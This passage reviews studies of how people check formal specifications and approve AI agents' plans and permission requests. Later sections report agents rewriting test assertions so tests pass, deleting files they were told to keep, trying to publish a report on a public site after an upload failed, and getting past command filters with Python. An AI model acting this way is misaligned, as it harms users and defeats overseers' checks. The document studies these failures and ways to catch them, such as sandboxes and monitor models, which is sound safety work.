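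To see whether people could judge such plans, the researchers had 100 crowd workers each compare 38 plans with commands. About 36% of the workers scored below 68%, which the researchers attributed to low effort. They concluded that a "genuine user" would be right 75% to 100% of the time. This reasoning is partly circular, because people who tried hard but found the task difficult would also have scored low.

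From these separate results, Danas and colleagues estimated that a complete system would interpret 94% to 99% of commands correctly, but they did not measure this. The figures are consistent with assuming that users correct the network's mistakes and never overrule a correct translation. But a robot can't identify the commands it has misinterpreted. If it consulted the user about every command, and the user picked the right plan 75% of the time, accuracy would fall to about 74%, which is worse than using the network alone.

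*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that needs no initial list of candidates because it generates all LTL formulas up to a chosen size. It keeps those that agree with the user's answers so far, takes a simple one as its current hypothesis, picks a second formula and computes a plan that satisfies only one of the two. The user accepts or rejects the plan, which eliminates one of the two formulas and often many others. If no such plan exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the program drops the second without asking the user.

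In their example, a user wants a robot to deliver each object before it picks up the next:

G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)).

At one point the program's hypothesis requires only that every pickup has a later delivery. The program shows the user a plan in which the robot picks up twice before delivering. The user rejects the plan, so the program discards the hypothesis. Before the program began comparing formulas, the user had given it a hint in ordinary language that a delivery should follow a pickup. With that hint, the program found the right formula after the user had judged 16 plans, compared with 20 without it.

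Roy and Huang tried the program on 36 target formulas. When it compared its hypothesis with every rival, it always found a formula equivalent to the target. With arbitrary sequences of events, it needed about 16 labelled plans on average, including ten it drew at random at the start, although it sometimes had to consider five million formulas. A quicker version compared the hypothesis with only three rivals and stopped if none of them led to a question. Because it stopped early, it found the target in only 40 to 64 of 80 runs in simulated environments, depending on how it ordered the rivals.

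The full version's guarantee holds only if the program generates the right formula and the answers are correct. In the tests, another program that knew the target gave all the answers, so the tests measured how many questions the method needs but not how well people would answer them. When the program used wrong hints to narrow its search, it found the target in only 54% to 74% of runs.

### Plans that only just obey the rules

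Software can also choose examples by robustness, the margin by which a plan satisfies an STL formula. If a rule requires x to be above a threshold c, the margin at any moment is x − c, and if x must be below c, it is c − x. For G, the margin is the smallest one in the interval, and for F it is the largest. For "and", it is the smaller of the two margins, and for "or" it is the larger. "Not" changes the sign.

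A positive result means that the plan satisfies the formula, and a negative one that it doesn't.

Suppose a robot must always stay more than 1 metre from a staircase and must at some moment come within 2 metres of its charger:

G[0,30](distance to stairs > 1) ∧ F[0,30](distance to charger < 2).

The table gives distances in metres for two plans at four moments. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that only these moments count.

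| Minute | Plan A, to stairs | Plan B, to stairs | Both plans, to charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.1 | 5 |
| 20 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 30 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Margin | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1.1 − 1 = 0.1 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 |

Plan A has an overall margin of 1.5, the smaller of 2 and 1.5. Plan B has a margin of 0.1. Both obey the rules, but a user who watches plan B may decide that a robot 1.1 metres from the stairs is too close and that the threshold should be higher.

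Software can search for permitted plans with the smallest margins and show them to the checker. After their 2024 experiment, Hurley and colleagues wanted software to generate edge cases, and this search would be one way to do that. The user studies in this section all used examples selected in other ways, so they can't show whether small-margin plans help people find failures.

Small margins are better at exposing a badly chosen threshold than a missing rule. On the grid, the path through the hazard reaches the goal just as the other 251 do, so it has the same margin. The margin also doesn't show how close a robot came to missing a deadline, because F counts only the best moment in its interval. A robot that reaches the charger at minute 29 can score as well as one that gets there at minute 3. When a formula mixes units, such as metres and battery percentage, someone also has to decide how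 many metres should count the same as one percentage point.

### Generated tests

Programmers often find unexpected failures with property-based testing. They state a property, such as "sorting a list does not change its length", and a tool tries it on hundreds of random inputs. If an input breaks the property, the tool usually reduces it to a smaller one that still breaks it. A tool could test a specification in the same way, by generating random plans that the specification permits and checking each one against properties the user expects to hold. Somebody still has to write the properties, but writing one expectation at a time is easier than formalising the whole intent.

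Random plans can easily miss rare failures, though. Roy and Huang used them to test the wrong formulas that their quicker version settled on in simulated environments. Sixty random plans exposed 3 of the 135 wrong formulas, and 300 plans exposed 21. For the undetected formulas, random plans revealed a difference at most 0.2% of the time.

Recent language models are also good at turning a requirement in English into examples that a correct specification should accept or reject, and these examples catch many of the faulty specifications that people write. PICK also gets examples from its language model, because the strings PICK computes itself can be hard to interpret. The date 10-10-2012 may separate two expressions, but it doesn't show the user whether the day or the month comes first. A language model might suggest 22-04-2012, in which 22 can only be the day.

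### Which examples help people

Danas (2016) tested minimal counterexamples on crowd workers in *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research* and found that they helped in some cases and did harm in others. Researchers have long assumed that the smallest example is best. Saghafi and Dougherty (2014) argued in *Razor* that anything in an example beyond what the rules require is a distraction, and compared the ideal example to a minimal bug report.

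In *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*, Danas, Nelson and colleagues (2017) then tried it on 60 students in a university logic course. The students had specified a method of freeing computer memory that releases an object once nothing refers to it. The method fails when objects refer to one another in a ring, because each object keeps the next from being released. The students saw counterexamples and had to write a rule that banned all such rings. The software showed 35 students the smallest counterexamples and the other 25 the largest.

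Most students in the first group, 28 of 35, abandoned the minimal examples for the software's ordinary output, and 10 of the 25 in the other group also went back to the ordinary output. Of the seven who kept using minimal examples, three banned all rings and three banned only objects that refer to themselves. The smallest possible ring is a single object that refers to itself, so the minimal examples had drawn attention only to that case. Of the 15 students who kept using large examples, only 2 found the right rule. Too few students remained in either group to compare their success rates with any confidence.

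An engineer who repairs a robot's specification could make the same mistake. If the software shows the shortest losing plan, in which the robot drives straight into the hazard, the engineer may ban that route and leave the longer ones open. It would be safer to show several dissimilar losing plans and to search again after each repair.

Danas and colleagues also studied what helps when no example exists because the rules contradict one another. Software can then highlight a small set of rules that can't all hold, called an unsatisfiable core. Of 28 students who saw one, 22 chose the right repair from three options. The study had no group without highlighting, so it is unclear how much the highlighting helped.

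Showing people cases that the rules forbid may also help. In *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022) asked 848 crowd workers to work out hidden rules from pictures. One rule was that exactly two blobs in a group must be cooking. Some people saw only permitted pictures, one at a time. For others, every third picture was forbidden and labelled as such. Everyone then classified eight new pictures.

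| Setting | Only permitted examples | Every third example forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Blobs at a ritual meal | 69% | 77% |
| Blobs at a family dinner | 69% | 84% |
| Spaceship routes | 72% | 76% |

Only the improvement for the family dinner was statistically significant. Showing three or six permitted pictures at once made no difference. In interviews, students said they looked at a forbidden picture and guessed which rule it broke, then checked whether any permitted picture broke it too. Seeing a forbidden plan beside a similar permitted one might help someone checking a specification understand what a rule covers. But the participants were trying to discover rules, not to decide whether the rules were the ones they wanted.

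### Letting people ask for examples

In all these studies, software chose the examples, but *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people request them. Its system searches recordings of a trained agent, in this case a car on a simulated motorway. The user picks conditions from menus, such as "starts in lane 1 behind another car" and "ends in lane 4". The system turns these into a temporal logic formula and plays clips that satisfy it.

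Forty people without training in logic, recruited online, learned the system and then matched queries with clips and with English descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90% chose the right answer from four options. In around 90% of all mistakes, people either confused being behind a car with being in front of one or ignored the condition that applied to the middle of the clip. The second mistake is worrying for plan checking because a specification often has to constrain what happens along the way.

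A smaller experiment was closer to a search for failures. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI had to find out what made a faulty car start trying to hit other vehicles. The trigger was being in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. Four of the eight students who used ASQ-IT identified it exactly, compared with one of the five who watched clips that an algorithm had selected as important. The groups are far too small to settle which method is better, but the students worked in noticeably different ways. Six of the ASQ-IT users revised their first guess, and some deliberately asked for clips that could prove them wrong. One student who couldn't choose the clips said that seeing a hundred more "wouldn't help me because I need to refute".

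ASQ-IT users have to think of what to ask for, so they won't see a failure they don't suspect. The system also searches only recorded behaviour. If a query returns no dangerous clip, the agent hasn't done the dangerous thing in those recordings, but the agent's rules may still permit it.

### When every candidate leaves out the same rule

A program that looks for disagreements among candidates can't target a mistake that they all share. If none of the candidates for the grid mentions the hazard, they all permit the path through it, so the program finds no disagreement that would lead it to show that path. PICK's success with dates doesn't answer this objection, because the four candidates were wrong in different ways, and comparing them revealed their errors.

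Prasad and colleagues suggest getting candidates from several language models, or altering a formula to imitate known misconceptions. Both would add variety, but they might not add a rule that nobody had thought of. An engineer could also write extra candidates using the guide words from hazard studies. For the parcel-delivery robot, the guide word "as well as" suggests a version of the specification that also keeps the robot out of the sterile room. Software would find a route that the original permits and the new version forbids, and the user would say whether the difference matters.

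Sometimes the candidates can't express the missing rule. *CEDAR*, by Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi (2026), describes a system that turns instructions for an agent in the game Minecraft into formal rules. When the instruction was to keep collecting diamonds but sleep at night, the agent found a diamond and obeyed the constraint in all five trials, while none of four comparison methods did both in any trial. Chen and colleagues note that their guarantee covers only the rules the system has learned. The system first selects the events and conditions that seem relevant. If it leaves out one that the instruction depends on, the rules can miss part of the user's meaning and still pass every available check.

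How the software displays a plan matters for the same reason. A program that represents only pickups and deliveries might present each plan as a list of those events, and the user can't object to a hazard that isn't on the list. If the program drew the plan on a full map, the user might notice the hazard even though the program wasn't designed to detect it.

The remaining objection is that people misjudge examples. In PICK, every wrong answer gives the correct candidate a downvote, and two downvotes eliminate it. Suppose a user judges 14 plans, the median for people who found the right formula for "Red is on in exactly one state", and makes mistakes independently. If each answer has a 95% chance of being right, the correct candidate survives with probability

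0.95¹⁴ + 14 × 0.05 × 0.95¹³ ≈ 85%.

If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, the target formula survives only 58% of the time. Roy and Huang's program discards a formula after a single conflicting answer, so a user who is right 95% of the time would have only a 44% chance of keeping the target through 16 plans. A program for real users would have to tolerate some mistakes, perhaps by repeating questions. Repetition won't help people who misunderstand what they see, because they will give the same wrong answer again.

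People checking a specification unaided may dismiss a losing plan because they think no sensible robot would follow it. This misjudgement may do less harm when software presents the plan, because the software has already established that the rules permit it and the user only has to decide whether it would be acceptable.

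## People approving the plans of AI agents

Many people already read plans that AI agents write in ordinary language and decide whether the agents may go ahead, whereas few will ever read a temporal logic formula. Such an agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running commands, editing files or filling in web forms. Its plan is also a specification, because many executions (complete sequences of actions) can fit its wording.

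### "Clear old files to free space"

Suppose an agent plans to fix a full laptop, and one step reads "clear old files to free space". Any of these executions would fit:

- It empties the recycle bin.
- It deletes installers that have sat in the downloads folder for a year.
- It moves last year's videos to an external drive.
- It deletes everything that nobody has opened for two years, including the only copies of the family photographs.

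The last one is harmful, but it fits the wording as well as the others do and probably frees the most space. A reviewer who pictures the agent emptying the recycle bin and then approves the plan has checked only one way of carrying it out. A plan that said "Delete installers over a year old from the downloads folder" would leave the reviewer much less to imagine.

More careful reading can't prevent every accident, because agents also break their instructions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. One agent deleted files that its user had asked it to archive. Another was supposed to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all of the project's code. The instructions didn't permit either deletion, so these were failures of verification rather than validation.

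### Plausible plans with mistakes in them

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out one step at a time. It ran on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so its success rates don't reflect what current agents can do. How people respond to a plausible plan has probably changed less.

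The researchers divided participants into four groups of 60 to 64. One group could change nothing, one could edit the plan, one could intervene while the agent carried it out, and one could do both. People who edited plans could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. Those who could intervene saw each action before it happened, and could let it proceed, give feedback or choose a different action.

For each task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. The table shows the answers of the two groups that couldn't edit plans, and how often the agent succeeded when nobody intervened.

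| Task | Researchers' view of the plan | People who trusted it | Correct results without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79–89% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90–97% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94–97% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 84–87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, 87% of people trusted the flawed plans, the same share as trusted the correct ones. Some of that trust was reasonable, since the flawed plan for the credit card usually worked. The flawed currency plan always failed because it put the user's two transactions into one step, and the agent, which could perform only one action per step, left one out. Early stopping doesn't explain people's trust in this plan well, because there was no successful execution for them to find. They probably assumed the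 agent would do everything the step mentioned.

The trip to Japan fits early stopping better. The plan covered everything the user had asked for, and the researchers gave it full marks. But in one step the agent had to select a suggested itinerary, and the agent usually picked one that didn't match the request. This plan was also invalid by the strict definition, but anyone who pictured the agent choosing a suitable itinerary would have approved it.

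Letting people edit plans had mixed results. It raised the success rate for the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but people also damaged correct plans. In the alarm task, editing reduced correct results from 95% to 75% when nobody supervised the execution, and from 89% to 82% when somebody did. Supervision, which let people stop each action, helped most with the trip task, where it raised the success rate from 6% to 23% among people who hadn't edited the plan.

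Overall, neither kind of involvement made people's trust better match the quality of the plan or the result, and both made the work more demanding. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

### Revising a plan

People often ask an agent to revise its plan before they approve it. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects people's judgement. Thirty people assessed plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Half of the plans from the language model GPT-4o were wrong.

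In one version of the task, participants accepted or rejected the model's plan and then learned whether it was correct. In another, they chose which of two lines a revision should start from, the model rewrote the plan from there, and they accepted or rejected the result. With revision, their accuracy was 69% rather than 76%, and their trust in the planner was 4.45 rather than 3.85 on a seven-point scale. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the study suggests but does not establish that helping to revise a plan can make people trust the planner more while judging its plans less accurately.

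The difference in trust may also have a simpler cause. People in the version without revision gave their final rating just after learning whether the plan was right, and half the time it was wrong. Those who had revised a plan weren't told whether it was right. Outside the laboratory, people who approve a revised plan don't find out either, at least until something goes wrong.

Explanations significantly raised accuracy, to 88%. But these explanations stated whether the plan was correct and named any mistake, and participants read them before deciding. Anyone who believed them would have scored 100%. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, so the result doesn't show that an agent's account of its own plan would help.

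### What people do with permission requests

Many coding agents also ask for permission while they work, for example before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. These figures don't measure how often users make mistakes, since most requests are probably harmless and a person may reject a safe plan because they want something else.

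To measure errors in manual approval, Anthropic had an outside firm give coding work to 1,053 professional testers. Partway through, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to publish figures that make manual approval look bad.

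Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the seven extras, taking about eight seconds per decision. Some of the extras were harmless. For example, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

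Surveys suggest that people check an agent's results more carefully than its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of that half, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, and the difference was not significant. Yet an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the code.

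Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

### When the tests pass

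The closest evidence on whether people stop checking after an apparent success comes from a programming experiment. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the built-in tests didn't catch. The researchers had warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions.

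One program, for instance, was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts. In 65 attempts they did at least one check beyond the built-in tests. But in 34 of the 43 failures, nothing they did could have revealed the defect. They ran the same example again, asked the agent to check its own work, or tested for some other problem. In another five failures they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise what it meant, and in four they found the defect but couldn't fix it.

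A passing test resembles a winning plan because it shows that the program works in one case. One participant said of the tests that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) also describes developers who treated test results as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Those who found a defect also needed time to repair it and test again, so the shorter times don't by themselves show that people stopped checking early. In 79% of the failures, people rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so most of them thought they had checked enough.

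Halfway through, participants learned how their first three solutions had done. Their success rate on hidden defects then rose from 28% to 51%, although they were no more likely to do extra checks. Dissanayake and colleagues found that the checks were more relevant to what each task required and that participants interpreted the results better.

### Why people approve too readily

A reviewer who approves a harmful plan may have satisficed, but habituation, time pressure and deference to automation can also lead to approval, and each explanation makes different predictions.

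| Cause | Why the person approves | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | They have pictured one execution that works | More errors when a good execution comes easily to mind |
| Habituation | Repeated requests have dulled their attention | More errors as the requests add up |
| Time pressure | They think checking would take too long | Fewer errors when they have more time |
| Deference to automation (automation bias) | They assume the system is right | Fewer errors when they believe a person wrote the plan |

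The evidence for habituation is the most direct. Anthropic's testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. But if they had stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would still have missed about 83% overall, instead of 86%. Habituation during the session therefore explains little of the failure, though some testers may already have been habituated by their jobs.

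Satisficing also explains those misses poorly, because a person who reads and understands a clearly dangerous command doesn't need to search for a harmful execution. Most of the testers probably hadn't read the command properly, or hadn't cared enough to object.

Habituation may also build up over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30% in the first half of each person's reviews to 37% in the second half, while approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments as they gained experience.

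Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation because they would expect reviewers whose trust was well founded to keep inspecting code as thoroughly as before. But reviewers comment mainly when they find something to object to, so better code would also attract fewer comments. The researchers had no direct measure of the code's quality and acknowledge that it may have improved. In January 2025 the reviewers approved agents' code less often than people's, which gives some reason to doubt that they deferred to machines from the start.

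In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer requests did worse, which suggests that the number of requests is not the main problem. A group of 35 people set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. They then saw 11 requests on average instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. Perhaps setting rules had made them feel protected. The comparison is imperfect because some of them joined after random assignment had ended, and because their rules determined which requests they saw.

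There is little evidence on time pressure beyond self-reports. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. One interviewee complained that an agent saves no time if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. None of these researchers varied how long people had to decide.

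None of these studies showed people the same plan attributed to a person, which would help separate satisficing from deference. Someone who approves a plan after a quick look may have pictured it going well, or may trust the agent. The data can show that attention declines with repetition, but they can't yet show how much each of the other three causes contributes to the errors people make from the beginning.

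### The agent keeps looking

The reviewer pictures one way of carrying out the plan, but the agent chooses which way to use. If one way fails, the agent looks for another that completes the task, so it may try several.

This can lead to problems like those in some of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. Agents faced with failing tests changed the assertions, the lines in a test that state what result the code should give, instead of fixing the code. This follows the instruction "make the tests pass" literally but defeats its purpose, because the tests are there to show whether the code works. A developer who approved such an instruction would almost certainly have expected the agent to fix the code.

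An obstacle can make an agent more likely to carry out a plan in a way its approver didn't expect. In an incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it. Someone who had approved "share the report" while the drive was working would have had little reason to think of that site.

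Other dangers become visible only while the agent is working. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen and found that they refused to do harm when the user stated it, but did the same harm when only the screen revealed it. In one test, the decisive fact was in an email that the agent did not need to open and that a person approving the plan beforehand would not have read. A DeepSeek model opened the email in 48% of runs. It did harm in 14% of those runs and in 88% of the runs in which it left the email unread.

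### Two hundred approvals

Suppose each approved plan has a 0.5% chance of a harmful execution, and that the plans are independent of one another. The chance of at least one harmful execution in 200 approvals is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Each approval is reasonable on its own, but the reviewer sees an average of 199 harmless results for every harmful one and so has plenty of reason to become less careful.

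If the risks are not independent, people still average one harmful execution each in their first 200 approvals, but the chance of having at least one is no longer 63%. For example, a few users' folders may be so badly organised that agents often delete the wrong files. Harmful executions would then be concentrated among those users, and fewer than 63% of people would have one.

A better checker makes a large difference over this many decisions. If 0.5% is the risk before anyone checks, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful executions, as the testers did with dangerous commands, reduces the 63% only to 58%. One who catches 89% reduces it to about 10%. Dangers may be harder to spot in real plans than in those commands, which would make both results worse.

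### Narrower permissions

Restricting an agent's permissions is the most direct way to make a specification safer, because it rules out harmful ways of carrying out the plan without anyone having to think of them all. If an agent can write only to the downloads folder, a plan to "clear old files" can't delete photographs stored elsewhere, even if the reviewer never considered that risk.

But the limit has to apply to what the agent does to the files. Many coding agents use filters that look for forbidden commands, but Zhong and colleagues found that agents could get around them. A filter that blocks the usual command for deleting a file may still let the agent delete it with a line of Python.

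A sandbox, which confines the agent to certain files and connections, is harder to get around. But it also blocks some legitimate work and may need new settings for each new task, which is why Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance. People often abandon restrictions that get in their way. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent start with permission checks switched off.

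### Actions the user can undo

Reversible actions help with failures that neither the user nor the agent foresaw. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that shows an agent what each command did and keeps the agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks where a command had a hidden destructive effect. In the other three, the change looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject it.

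The user then reviews what has happened to the files. Like distinguishing examples, this makes the review easier because the user doesn't have to imagine what might happen. But someone who skims a long list of changes can still accept a bad one, and restoring files from a copy doesn't undo actions such as sending a password to a stranger.

### Approval at the risky step

A reviewer learns more from a request to delete 4,312 named files than from a plan to delete old files. The agent makes the request after searching for the files, so the reviewer no longer has to guess what "old" means. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of people said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

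Asking people to approve only risky actions may not be enough to make them reject those actions. In another of Yan's groups, a language model approved eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. People in this group still approved those seven 46% of the time, slightly more often than people who had to decide on every action.

The request also has to show what the action will do. An ordinary command to build a program can run hidden code that reads the user's passwords, and this isn't visible in the command itself. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an automated approver that first runs a command in a temporary copy of the files and checks what changed, and reports a delay of about half a second for commands it allows. Showing people the same information might help them too, since developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues who inspected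 lists of code changes were less likely to approve dangerous commands without close review.

### A second model that looks for failures

Anthropic's automated check, a second model that examines each action, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment where testers rejected 13.6% of them. Its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. When the research company Apollo attacked it with invented examples, it missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements.

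Anthropic doesn't report how often the check blocked safe commands in the experiment with the testers. The comparison is incomplete without that figure, because a check that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The check also focuses on actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Rewriting a test so that it passes is none of these, so a model looking for dangerous commands could easily let it through. To catch it, the second model would need to look for ways the agent could follow the plan and still disappoint the user. It could then show the reviewer the worst execution the plan permits before they approve it, much as a premortem helps a team see how its plan could fail.
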